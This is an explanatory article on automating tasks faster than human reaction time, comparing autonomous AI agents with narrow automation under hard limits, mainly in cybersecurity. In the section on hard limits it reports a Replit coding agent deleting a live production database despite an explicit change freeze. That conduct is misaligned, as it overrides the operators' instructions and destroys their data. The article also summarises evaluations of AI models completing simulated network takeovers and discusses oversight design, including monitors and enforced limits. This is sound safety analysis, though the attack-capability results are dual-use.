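# Automating tasks whose response deadlines are shorter than human reaction time

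## Human response times and the tasks that outrun them

Some tasks leave less time than a person needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. Emergency braking is an everyday example. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 42 m in the 1.5 s that a surprised driver may take to react, and about 6 m in the 0.2 s that an automated system might need. Stock exchanges, power grids, air defences and computer networks also have such tasks, some with far shorter deadlines than braking, and engineers automated many of them long ago.

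How much freedom the machine should have is less settled. A relay just opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a threshold, whereas an AI agent defending a network may pick an action that nobody listed in advance. Both act before anyone can approve, but they can go wrong in different ways, and it is much harder to say who is responsible for the agent's choices than for the relay's setting.

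### How long people take

The fastest thing a person can do on cue is press a button when a light appears. Psychologists call the delay simple reaction time. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a mean of 231 ms for 1,469 adults in New Zealand, or 213 ms after subtracting the delay of the screen and mouse. Results from other large studies it lists range from 233 ms to 397 ms. Part of that spread probably comes from slow equipment, which can add as much as 100 ms.

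Having to choose between responses more than doubles the reaction time. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, the same team (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) showed coloured letters to nearly the same group of people, who pressed one button for a blue P and another for everything else. The mean response took 550 ms, and 6.5% of answers were wrong. Comparable studies range from 475 ms to 801 ms. Easier choices take less time. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, young adults took an average of 365 ms to match a left or right arrow and older adults took 414 ms, but these averages exclude slow responses because the test allowed only 500 ms per answer.

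Reaction time depends heavily on expectation, and drivers, unlike the people in these tests, usually aren't waiting for a signal. The standard braking figures, recounted in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016), are 0.70–0.75 s for a fully anticipated event, 1.25 s for a common but unexpected one, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 s for a real surprise. Road designers assume 2.5 s, which *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis* describes as a cautious allowance for varied drivers and hazards rather than a typical time. Some of the delay comes from working out what the object is. According to the road-design guide of the US highway officials' association, AASHTO (1994), a driver has to compare a shape ahead with nearby walls, trees and poles before knowing whether it is moving.

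Markkula and colleagues dispute the standard figures. They analysed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes, and measured urgency by how quickly the image of the vehicle ahead grew on the driver's retina relative to its size. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after that measure reached a threshold, and sooner when the situation was more urgent. On this account, a driver who brakes 1.5 s after the brake lights ahead come on isn't necessarily slow, because for part of that time there was little visible reason to brake hard. The 1.5 s in the opening example is therefore a rough figure for a hazard that appears suddenly. It may be too long even for that case, since they also cite evidence of surprised drivers braking within 1 s when the danger was urgent enough.

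People take even longer to respond when their attention has been elsewhere. Drivers in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) averaged 2.63 s to respond to a takeover request, even though the experimenters had told them about the procedure. In a simulator experiment at 70 mph, described by EE World, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take back control in ordinary traffic with no emergency. The median for drivers with nothing else to do was about 4.5 s, and individual times ranged from about 2 s to nearly 26 s. The time a driver takes to take hold of the wheel is only a lower bound on the time needed to understand the surrounding traffic.

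Informed review, in which a person examines the evidence and forms a view of what should happen, has no comparable benchmark figure because its length depends on the case. A familiar alarm may take an expert seconds, and an unfamiliar piece of code may take hours. The requirements for informed review are clearer. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as partly the capacity to make informed choices in adequate time. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for AI in software security, says the reviewer should see the evidence, its source and how uncertain the machine is, and should record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. Ghanem also recommends that organisations measure their own median review time, which seems the only sound way to get the figure, and compare it with the time available.

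### Where the time goes

Any response has four parts: sensing the event, deciding, acting, and the action taking effect. For the coloured-letter test, subtraction separates the first three fairly cleanly. Detecting a stimulus takes about 131 ms and moving the finger about 100 ms, which together make up the simple reaction. Deciding, which means telling the letters apart and selecting the button, takes the remaining 319 ms, almost three fifths of the total even though the test is a trivial two-way choice.

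In a car, limb movement and machinery take up a larger share of the response time. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* puts a driver's information processing at 0.45 s on average, with nearly all values between 0.22 s and 0.58 s. The foot must then reach the brake, make full contact and move the pedal, and the brakes take a moment to respond. Accident investigators allow 0.8–1.3 s for the whole sequence, according to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*. Warnings help only with the sensing part, and they add delays of their own. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains that a sensor must detect the braking car, or that car must generate and transmit a radio message, before the driver sees any alert.

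Automation shortens the time needed to sense and decide, but not the time the brakes take to act. The 0.2 s in the opening example is the upper end of a range in *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (2020), which allows a driverless car up to 0.1 s to sense a hazard and up to 0.1 s to react. Whole systems take longer. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) gives an end-to-end time of 277 ms for the software of a driverless race car, against 600–700 ms for typical drivers. In *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, Taylor (2024) sent a pedestrian dummy out from behind a fence in front of ten production cars. The median time from half the dummy being visible to full braking was 1.17 s, and single runs ranged from 0.76 s to 1.97 s. A human figure on the same basis would also have to include the time for brake force to build, so the machine is still faster, but by much less than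 a comparison of 1.5 s with 0.2 s suggests.

Some automated decision-makers are slower than humans. *DrivingBench* (2026) put general-purpose AI models in charge of a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they worked out the next command. The median time from a model's previous action to its next motion command ranged from 4.9 s for the quickest model, Astra, to 22.2 s for the slowest, Fable, so a surprised human driver would have braked sooner than any of them. With Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 m between capturing the camera frame the model relied on and accepting the resulting command.

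*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that added artificial delay to the commands of a purpose-built driving model. With delays of up to 100 ms, the model completed at least 91% of its routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms it completed fewer than one route in ten. The 150 ms limit is shorter than a simple human reaction, but it applies to that particular controller and not to driving in general. People drive every day with longer delays, presumably because they look ahead and plan for what they see.

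### The deadline ratio

A single number captures whether a person can take part in a decision:

deadline ratio = response deadline ÷ human response time

The response deadline is the time within which an action must take effect to prevent the harm or secure the benefit. The human response time is the time a competent person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. When the ratio of the deadline to the human response time is below 1, no person can approve the action in time. Ghanem uses almost the same ratio, called "time-criticality", which divides the decision window by the time a competent person needs for review.

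The response time and the deadline have to be measured from the same event, or the dispute over brake lights and looming cars will recur in other fields. Human response times also vary. If the median response time equals the deadline, half of all people will respond too late, which is why road designers use 2.5 s instead of the average.

Braking shows how to calculate a deadline. In Taylor's tests, the dummy came into view 1.4 to 1.8 s before the collision would occur. To stop in time, a car travelling at speed *v* with *T* seconds to impact must reach full braking, at deceleration *a*, within *T* − *v*/2*a* seconds. If *T* is 1.6 s and *a* is 8 m/s², a fair assumption for a dry road, the deadline is about 0.8 s at 48 km/h and 1.0 s at 32 km/h. For a driver who needs 1.5 s to react, the ratio of deadline to reaction time is 0.5 to 0.7. For one who reacts in 1 s, it is close to 1 at the lower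 speed, before allowing for the time the brakes take to build up force. The median production car, at 1.17 s, is also somewhat late by this calculation, which fits Taylor's report that some runs ended in a collision. Late braking still lowers the speed of impact, so this deadline is gradual, unlike some others.

In the figures below, only the reaction times and the pedestrian deadline of 1.4–1.8 s are based on published research. The other four deadlines and both review times are round-number assumptions, suitable only for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

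| Task | Response deadline | What the person must do | Human response time | Deadline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic trade | 100 microseconds (assumed) | Choose between two responses | 0.55 s | 0.0002 |
| Short circuit on a power line | 0.1 s (assumed) | Choose between two responses | 0.55 s | 0.2 |
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 0.8–1.0 s | React to a surprise | 1.5 s | 0.5–0.7 |
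| Missile defence | 30 s (assumed) | Review whether the track is hostile | 2 min (assumed) | 0.25 |
| Network intrusion | 10 min (assumed) | Review the evidence of an attack | 30 min (assumed) | 0.33 |

For the trade and the short circuit, 0.55 s is too low an estimate of human response time. It is the time a person takes to tell a blue P from an orange one, and no trader or grid operator could diagnose a fault that quickly, so the true ratios are lower. Training and better displays cannot enable a person to meet either deadline, because both are shorter than the simple reaction time of roughly 0.2 s.

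Missile defence and network intrusion belong here because a person has to judge whether the radar track is an airliner, or whether the suspicious login is a colleague working late, and that takes review. Their deadlines of 30 s and ten minutes are about 55 and 1,100 times as long as a choice reaction, which is ample time to press a button but can be too short to understand the case. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page about much larger stakes, makes the underlying point that humans need time to make choices that are not random. It also lists the reply that AI may speed up the detection of risks along with the risks. When people approve a machine's decision faster than they can understand the case, their approval adds little beyond a formal sign-off.

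The result for these slower tasks depends heavily on the assumed review time. Halving it raises the ratios only to 0.5 and 0.67. If an analyst could settle an intrusion in ten minutes, that ratio would reach 1, and better tools might well make this possible for common attacks. But twenty alerts an hour, at thirty minutes each, would keep ten analysts continuously busy. With fewer analysts, the queue would grow, and the last alert's wait would add to its effective review time.

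### In, on and out of the loop

Human oversight is often classified by where the person stands relative to the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop supervises while the machine acts and can halt it. A person out of the loop learns of actions afterwards, if at all. Ghanem argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether the speaker means approval or supervision.

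When the ratio is below 1, a human by definition cannot approve an action before its deadline, but a supervisor can still stop the actions that follow. For example, if a faulty trading program sends an order every 100 microseconds, a supervisor who spots the fault at once and needs 0.55 s to hit the stop button will halt it after about 5,500 orders. This may be well worth doing because it prevents further orders, but it does not undo those already sent. A human veto over a fast task therefore protects only to the extent that the early damage is bearable or reversible.

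So only another machine can monitor a task below ratio 1. This separate automated check watches the acting system and can block, stop or replace its actions within the deadline. People set the rules beforehand, including which actions the machine may take without asking (its action envelope), and afterwards examine what it did. Ghanem allows that a simple watchdog program can trigger a halt, but insists that someone must take responsibility for trusting the watchdog and setting its thresholds.

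A list that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 gives a rationale for this division of labour. As Schoettle (2017) summarises it in *Sensor Fusion*, the list credits machines with speed and consistency, and people with reasoning under ambiguity. AI models now handle ambiguity well enough to make that part of the list look dated, but the advice to use human judgement where there is time for it still holds.

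Liu and Xu observe that autonomous systems outpace human reactions, which makes direct supervision impossible. They also want people to make the final determination in high-risk operations, such as those involving autonomous weapons and surgical robots. People cannot do this when the deadline is shorter than human reaction time. Somebody has to give up the final human say over the individual action, accept a slower response, or leave the task undone.

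That choice leads to three positions. The first would give the task to an autonomous agent, which chooses its own actions towards a goal, including actions nobody listed in advance. The second would use only narrow automation, which takes a fixed set of actions under preset conditions, with an automated monitor and hard limits that the acting system cannot exceed. The third would slow the task until the ratio rises above 1 and a person can decide.

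## The case for autonomous agents

A company could tell an autonomous agent to keep intruders out of its payroll system and leave it free to disconnect a laptop, cancel a stolen password or repair a faulty program, in no preset order. Most advocates of this freedom work in network security or defence, and they usually want it only where approval would come too late. An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, would leave decisions in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics to people, and considers lethal weapons a much harder case than computer networks.

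### Why hand over the decision

The argument starts from the cost of waiting. While an analyst reads the evidence, the intruder keeps copying files, so a correct decision that comes after the deadline has the same result as a missed activation, which means failing to act when action was needed. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *L* the loss that prompt action would avoid, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. If waiting would forfeit the whole of *L*, acting at once is better whenever

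*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose cutting off an employee's laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, and stopping an attack early saves $1 million. Acting immediately is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 1 in 5,000, so even a poor detector's alerts are worth acting on. For a hospital's patient-records server, shutting it down by mistake might cost as much as the attack, which would raise the threshold to one half.

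A preset rule can also cut off a laptop quickly, so that calculation alone does not show that an agent is needed. The case for an agent is that nobody can foresee every situation, especially when an opponent is looking for gaps in the rules. The security company CrowdStrike classed 82% of the attacks it detected in 2025 as free of malware, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026). The intruders tended to use legitimate tools and credentials instead, so a rule that blocks known malicious programs would have nothing to match. Defenders did broaden their rules long ago. Jericho (2026) recalls in *Zero Day Clock* that early intrusion-detection signatures matched particular catalogued flaws, and that later ones were more generic, in the hope of catching variations and perhaps unknown attacks.

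A new kind of attack doesn't always need a new kind of response, though. Disconnecting a machine stops an intruder there however they got in, so this argument supports flexible detection more than flexible response. It is strongest for repairs, because each flaw in a program needs its own patch.

Competition is another reason to use autonomous agents. An article in The Cipher Brief describes a contest between two sides that each repeat a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can shrink the first two steps to almost nothing for both sides. If only one side still has a person decide, the other side's cycle is orders of magnitude faster. The slower side must then drop human approval or risk losing, however much it values the safeguard.

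*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a more general version of this argument. It argues that once machines make better decisions than people, considering speed and quality together, competition drives people to give machines direct control. Drexler's examples are tactical tasks, such as guiding missiles, launching defensive ones, controlling vehicles and trading on financial markets, where a side that holds back may lose. He expects people to keep strategic decisions, which are less urgent. But most of the machines in his examples have one narrow job, and elsewhere in the report he argues that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value over collections of task-focused services. Drexler therefore supports machine control of fast actions, which is a weaker claim than that machines should be free to choose any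 action.

Advocates also argue that, for a growing number of tasks, machines make better decisions than people as well as faster ones. If so, automating those tasks doesn't sacrifice accuracy for speed, and requiring human approval makes the outcome worse even when there is time for it. Whether machines decide better depends on the task, and the evidence that they do comes mainly from finding and repairing software flaws.

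### How fast attackers move

The competition argument depends on attackers being so fast that human approval is what holds defenders back. One measure of their speed is the time from a software flaw's publication to its first use in an attack. The Cipher Brief's writer relies on the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that shows the mean falling below a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026, and projects one minute for 2028. Jericho, who works on a competing commercial database, objects that the site defines its measure in two incompatible ways, as the time until someone confirms an attack and as the time until an exploit becomes available. Hardly anyone kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018, when the series begins. For 2024, the tracker counts 320 flaws that attackers used before disclosure, while Jericho's database counts 89.

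Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, provide an independent check from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. They collected 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the "exploitation date" was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. After excluding backlog days, they could determine whether evidence of exploitation or of a fix came first for 366 flaws. Evidence of a fix came first for 307, by a median of 188 days, and evidence of exploitation came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days. They warn that both kinds of date can lag behind the real events.

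Other datasets give very different speeds. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), using the EU cybersecurity agency's database, finds a median time to exploitation of about 550 days for flaws published in 2019–2021 and between 3 and 11 days for those published in 2024–2026. It groups flaws by publication date, which biases the recent figure downwards because a flaw published this spring cannot yet have taken two years to exploit. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) avoids that bias by grouping flaws by when evidence of exploitation appeared. Its median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, while the share of flaws that attackers used on or before publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Attackers are probably getting faster, but the one-minute projection is not a sound basis for policy.

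Human approval is also not clearly what slows defenders on this timescale. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) cites a median time to patch of 43 days, up from 32, so removing an hour of review would change very little.

Speed matters more once an intruder is inside. The figures here come from companies that sell protection and are based on those companies' own cases. Besides CrowdStrike's, they include figures from Google's Mandiant, which Kutscher (2026) summarises in *M-Trends 2026*; ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026); and Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026).

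| Interval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First access to movement onto other systems | 29 min on average, 27 s at the fastest | CrowdStrike, via CyberScoop |
| First access to movement onto other systems | 34 min on average, 4 min at the fastest | ReliaQuest |
| First access to theft of data | 72 min in the fastest cases | Palo Alto Networks |
| First access to hand-off to a second criminal group | 22 s median, against more than 8 hours in 2022 | Kutscher |
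| Break-in to discovery | 14 days median, up from 11 | Kutscher |

With the 30-minute review assumed earlier, CrowdStrike's average gives a deadline ratio of almost 1, and its fastest case gives 0.015. An analyst who started work at the moment of the break-in could barely keep up with an average intruder and could not keep up with the fastest. Criminals who specialise in break-ins now often install the next group's tools during the initial infection, so the 22-second hand-off shows how little warning a minor alert gives but is a poor measure of how long the attack takes.

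The 14-day figure counts against this argument. In the median case, nobody knew for two weeks that there was anything to decide, so quicker approval would have made no difference. An agent might notice intrusions sooner, but that is a different benefit from responding faster once they are known. Kutscher also attributes most successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and systemic failures, and doesn't consider it a year in which AI directly caused the breaches.

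### What agents can do

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI models have completed entire simulated cyberattacks on their own. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over, an estimated 20 hours of work for a human expert. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. The newer version also solved a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

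These results make it plausible that an attacker could do without human operators. But the models were given access at the start, the networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also plotted progress against the amount of text the models processed, so the results don't show how many minutes a defender would have had.

The main test for defenders is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. For the final round in 2025, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, and the rules forbade any human help while the systems ran. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%), and Ghanem reports that 68% of those found had accepted patches. The systems also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws and patched 11 of them. Each competition task cost about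 $152 on average, far less than most expert work of this kind would cost.

The contest tested whether agents could work autonomously, but it did not test sub-second response. A defender usually has days or longer to repair an undiscovered flaw, and can test a patch before releasing it. Someone who must decide within half a minute whether to disconnect a server has no time to test that decision. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016 came closer to the speeds considered here. Ghanem recounts that the competing machines found, exploited and patched flaws in seconds. The newer contest is better evidence that agents can devise repairs nobody listed in advance.

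Evidence is starting to appear from company use as well as contests. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to its Mythos Preview model for defensive work through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared those firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not get the model. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 1.4%.

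Much of that fall in the share of flaws exploited comes from the larger number of disclosures, since the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk reads the pattern as a sign that the model found flaws before attackers did. The pattern fits that reading but doesn't show that attacks became rarer. The firms also decided what to publish, so the study supports using AI to find flaws but provides little evidence about removing approval. Garrity is more sceptical of the programme, having traced only 126 published flaws to Anthropic's announced 23,019 findings by mid-2026, but still expects access to such models to help defenders more than attackers.

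### What security chiefs say

IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) quoted several security executives who made this case at RSAC, a large security conference, in March 2026. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer at Google Cloud and president of its security products, called the idea of human-led defence "long gone". Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said that her team relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour, and that a human in the loop was not a long-term solution at scale. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said his company had already stopped using human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases".

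Others at the conference were unconvinced. Erez Yalon, head of security research at Checkmarx, found it hard to consider removing people completely when so many organisations lack mature security. David Boda, security chief at the Nationwide Building Society, would not let an agent lead his defences today, but he sees it as his job to make that possible because criminals will use the technology. In June, Infosecurity Magazine quoted Joe Slowik of Dataminr as saying that human-only solutions are "doomed to fail". He too expects people to keep making decisions, with AI gathering the evidence faster, so his warning is more about slow investigation than about human approval.

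Google Cloud, Checkmarx and Dataminr all sell security products or services. The views of Smith, Khalfan and Boda are more telling because they are responsible for defending their own organisations, but they too disagree with one another. Khalfan's remark is perhaps the most useful because it describes something a company has done. It is also the most limited, because PayPal started with the cases where it was most confident.

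To determine when a company's confidence is high enough, Randall Degges of Snyk, another security vendor, recommends logging the AI's decisions, having a person record whether they would have made the same ones, and removing the person as agreement approaches 100%. This is sensible, but it takes a lot of data. If reviewers agree with *n* decisions in a row, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 straight agreements. Attackers will also look for situations that the log doesn't contain. Nor can reviewers use the score to identify an AI that decides better than they do, because every disagreement counts against the AI.

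### Errors and who answers for them

Advocates of agents accept that some actions will be wrong, and propose detecting errors quickly, reversing them and adapting so that the agent doesn't repeat them. This approach works best where actions are easy to undo. An agent that wrongly disconnects 1% of laptops may be tolerable if it detects the error within a minute and reconnects them. The same error rate would be unacceptable for deleting files without a backup, because detecting the error wouldn't bring the files back.

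Detection is less reliable if the machine checking the action shares the weaknesses of the machine that chose it. Ghanem puts this formally for AI systems that write and test software. If *b* is the chance that the builder makes an error in a given case and *t* the chance that the tester misses it, then

share of cases in which an error escapes = mean of *b* × mean of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

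Suppose a system and its tester each fail in an average of 10% of cases. If their failures are unrelated, errors escape in 1% of cases. If both always fail on the same difficult cases, errors escape in 10%, and the tester is useless. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that reviews its own decisions. Ghanem treats shared failure across building, defending and testing as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly, but a company that wants quick correction has good reason to buy its checker from a different supplier or use a different method of checking.

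Under this position, the deployer answers for the agent's results. Nobody can justify each choice in advance, so the deployer accepts the consequences, much as an employer does for staff. That gives it an incentive to test the agent properly and to keep it away from actions whose consequences it couldn't afford to pay for. Ghanem argues that current rules already prevent an organisation from delegating accountability to a machine, and would also have people decide what the system is supposed to do and halt it as a last resort. Victims know whom to pursue, but the arrangement is harder on a deployer whose agent takes an action nobody authorised because of a defect in a model the deployer bought. The Cipher Brief's writer concedes that holding AI providers to account is difficult.

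### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A routine update, not an AI agent, caused the best-known failure of fast automated defence. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a configuration file to Windows computers running its protective software, to keep up with new attack techniques. The file required a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's automated validator had let the file through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

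The fault was detected reasonably quickly but took longer to reverse. Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but many of the crashed machines could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. An AI agent that could also change millions of machines at once could do the same damage, and its actions would be harder to test beforehand than a configuration file.

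Advocates reasonably reply that a system can decide quickly without sending the result to every machine at once. Had CrowdStrike sent the file to 1% of those machines first and watched for crashes, about 85,000 computers would have gone down in the same 78 minutes instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later adopted staged release for these files. Software can also run the stages, widening the release within minutes if the first group stays healthy, without waiting for a person.

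Staging leaves the remaining 99% of machines without the new protection until their turn comes, which matters if an attack is already spreading, and a ten-minute trial will miss a defect that takes a day to appear. Staging is still plainly worthwhile for faults that crash computers almost immediately. But it works by capping how many machines an action can reach before anyone has seen its effects, so advocates who rely on it have accepted a hard limit on the agent.

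## The case for narrow automation with hard limits

People can keep control of a very fast task by deciding in advance what the software may do. A company might let its security software disconnect up to 100 laptops but no servers, and require it to reconnect each laptop after an hour unless an analyst extends the block. During an attack, the software acts within milliseconds without further approval. The people who wrote the rule had days to discuss and test it, which was far more time than they needed.

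The drawback is that the people who wrote the rule did so without seeing the attack. The software will sometimes take a permitted action that is wrong for the case, and the rule will sometimes forbid the right one. Supporters of narrow automation accept this because they can work out beforehand how much damage a mistake could do.

### The action envelope

Ghanem's framework for security software turns this idea into rules. An accountable person defines the action envelope, which is the class of actions that the machine may take at speed and the bounds on them. The machine takes actions inside the envelope immediately, and people audit them later. Actions outside it wait for approval, and if one can't wait, the machine may not take it.

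Supporters of autonomous agents disagree mainly with that last rule. An agent could improvise against a new kind of attack, whereas a machine confined to an envelope has to let the attack continue until a person arrives. Ghanem would accept that loss and fill the envelope with actions the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time, such as throttling a burst of login attempts or quarantining a computer that is sending out data.

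The framework has five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the machine does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | May supply information | Perform the action | – |
| 1: advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| 2: approved autonomy | Prepares the action and carries it out once approved | Approve each action (in the loop) | Merging AI-written code that handles logins |
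| 3: bounded autonomy | Acts within the envelope | Supervise, halt and audit a sample (on the loop) | Blocking a source of traffic, with automatic expiry |
| 4: full autonomy | Acts | Learn of it afterwards, if at all (out of the loop) | Removing duplicate alerts |

Only levels 3 and 4 are possible when the deadline ratio is below 1. Five properties of an action determine the highest level it may have:

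- Consequence is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, people can undo the action. Ghanem ranks it as the most important property, because a reversible error is merely a cost.
- Time-criticality is almost the same as the deadline ratio.
- Verifiability is whether an independent check exists. A mathematical proof or a fixed test is worth more here than a second AI model, which may share the first one's blind spots.
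- Adversarial exposure is whether an opponent can influence the machine's inputs, or whether the action alters the defences themselves, for example by retraining a detector.

Level 4 requires a fast automatic undo, minor consequences, a strong independent check and little exposure to opponents. Level 3 suits urgent actions that are either reversible or independently verifiable, and actions that miss just one of the conditions for level 4. A person must approve any action with severe or hard-to-reverse consequences if there is time for review. The machine may only advise when there is no good independent check and the action has severe consequences or is open to manipulation. People always decide whether to change the envelope, disable a control or accept the remaining risk, so the machine cannot expand its own authority.

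For example, Ghanem allows level 3 for disconnecting a production server if the organisation has a tested, automatic way to restore it. Otherwise the action needs approval. With the ten-minute deadline and 30-minute review assumed earlier for a network intrusion, approval would come too late, so the machine may not disconnect a server without tested restoration in time. An organisation that wants faster defences therefore has a good reason to practise restoring its servers.

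The rule can place the same action at two levels. Cutting off a suspicious laptop is urgent and easy to undo, so it qualifies for level 3. But if the attacker could have provoked the alert and no independent check can confirm it, the action also meets the conditions for level 1. On a cautious reading, the lower level applies, which would rule out a lot of fast defence because attackers can influence much of what security software observes.

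Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to the accountable owner and reports no experiment. Ghanem predicts that when there are very many bounded actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving every one, because people who approve long runs of correct actions stop checking. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. The framework covers only software security, and Ghanem notes that physical systems would need separate treatment because people often can't reverse what those systems do.

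### Kinds of hard limit

Telling a machine its operating limits doesn't ensure that it stays within them. During a public trial in 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. A platform snapshot made the data recoverable. Ghanem points out that the remedies changed the system instead of adding more instructions. They separated development data from production data, improved recovery and introduced a planning mode in which the agent cannot act.

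A hard limit therefore has to operate outside the acting system. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, would place the check at the moment an agent calls a tool, such as a database or a payment service. Checking only once, when the task starts, isn't enough, because a valid login shows which agent is calling but not whether a particular payment falls within what the user delegated.

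The invented examples below show five kinds of limit.

| Limit | Example | What enforces it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | At most 100 laptops disconnected at once | The server that manages the laptops | Further requests go to an analyst |
| Rate | At most 10 emails a second | The mail server | Further emails wait |
| Spending | At most $1 million of share purchases | The broker that holds the account | The broker refuses new purchases but still allows sales |
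| Scope | Laptops only, never servers | Permissions on the software's account | The request fails and staff get an alert |
| Automatic expiry | Each block lasts one hour | A timer in the firewall | The connection returns unless an analyst extends the block |

Each kind of limit leaves a gap that another has to cover. A rate limit doesn't cap the total, so software limited to ten emails a second could still send 1.7 million over a weekend. An expiry time doesn't limit how long a block lasts if the software can renew it indefinitely. A scope limit that keeps the software away from servers would still let it disconnect every laptop in the company.

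What a system does when it reaches a limit matters as much as where the limit is set. Delaying orders may be fine for office supplies but dangerous for shares, since the price may move before the order goes through. A spending limit that also blocked sales would leave the firm unable to sell whatever it had just bought by mistake. When a block on an intruder expires with no analyst on duty, the intruder gets back in, so automatic expiry suits actions whose main danger is being triggered by mistake. Ideally, a system that reaches its limit enters a safe default state, where it can wait for a person without causing harm.

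### Worst-case exposure

A cap on the total puts a bound on the damage that doesn't depend on how fast anyone reacts. Suppose a faulty program takes *r* actions a second, each of which puts up to *s* dollars at risk, and people need *t* seconds to stop it. In that time it takes *r* × *t* actions and puts *r* × *s* × *t* dollars at risk. If an outside system refuses any action that would push the total above a cap, the total cannot exceed the cap either. So

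worst-case exposure = the smaller of the cap and (rate × size × time to stop)

A hypothetical trading program buys $2,000 of shares 100 times a second, or $200,000 every second. If staff need ten minutes to notice a fault and shut the program down, it will have bought $120 million of shares. A $1 million cap on total purchases would stop it after five seconds and 500 purchases, cutting the exposure by more than 99%. Trading programs do run out of control, as one did at the US firm Knight Capital in 2012.

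Faster staff reduce exposure much less than the cap does. If they halve their response time to five minutes, the exposure is still $60 million. To match the cap, they would have to notice, decide and act within five seconds. Once exposure reaches the cap, it no longer depends on the time to stop, so staff can spend an hour on the diagnosis without adding to it.

A badly built cap can allow more spending than intended. If the broker updates its running total only twice a second, the program can buy up to another $100,000 before the block takes effect. Twenty programs with a cap of $1 million each can together commit $20 million. A cap that resets every morning allows $5 million in a working week if staff just restart the program each day.

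A cap has to limit something that rises with the harm. Exposure differs from loss, since a firm that buys $1 million of shares by mistake can usually sell them again and lose only part of the money. A spending cap would be the wrong limit for a program that deletes files, because the program could spend almost nothing and still destroy years of work.

The owner also needs to set the cap above what normal work requires and below the loss the organisation can bear. If a busy day needs $3 million of purchases and the firm could survive a loss of only $1 million, no cap meets both conditions unless the firm could recover most of the money. By working this out in advance, the owner can at least find the problem before anything goes wrong. Setting the cap also partly settles who is responsible, because the owner has stated how large a mistake is acceptable and must answer for that figure. Ghanem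 gives this job to an accountable owner, separate from the people who approve actions or supervise the machine.

### Runtime assurance

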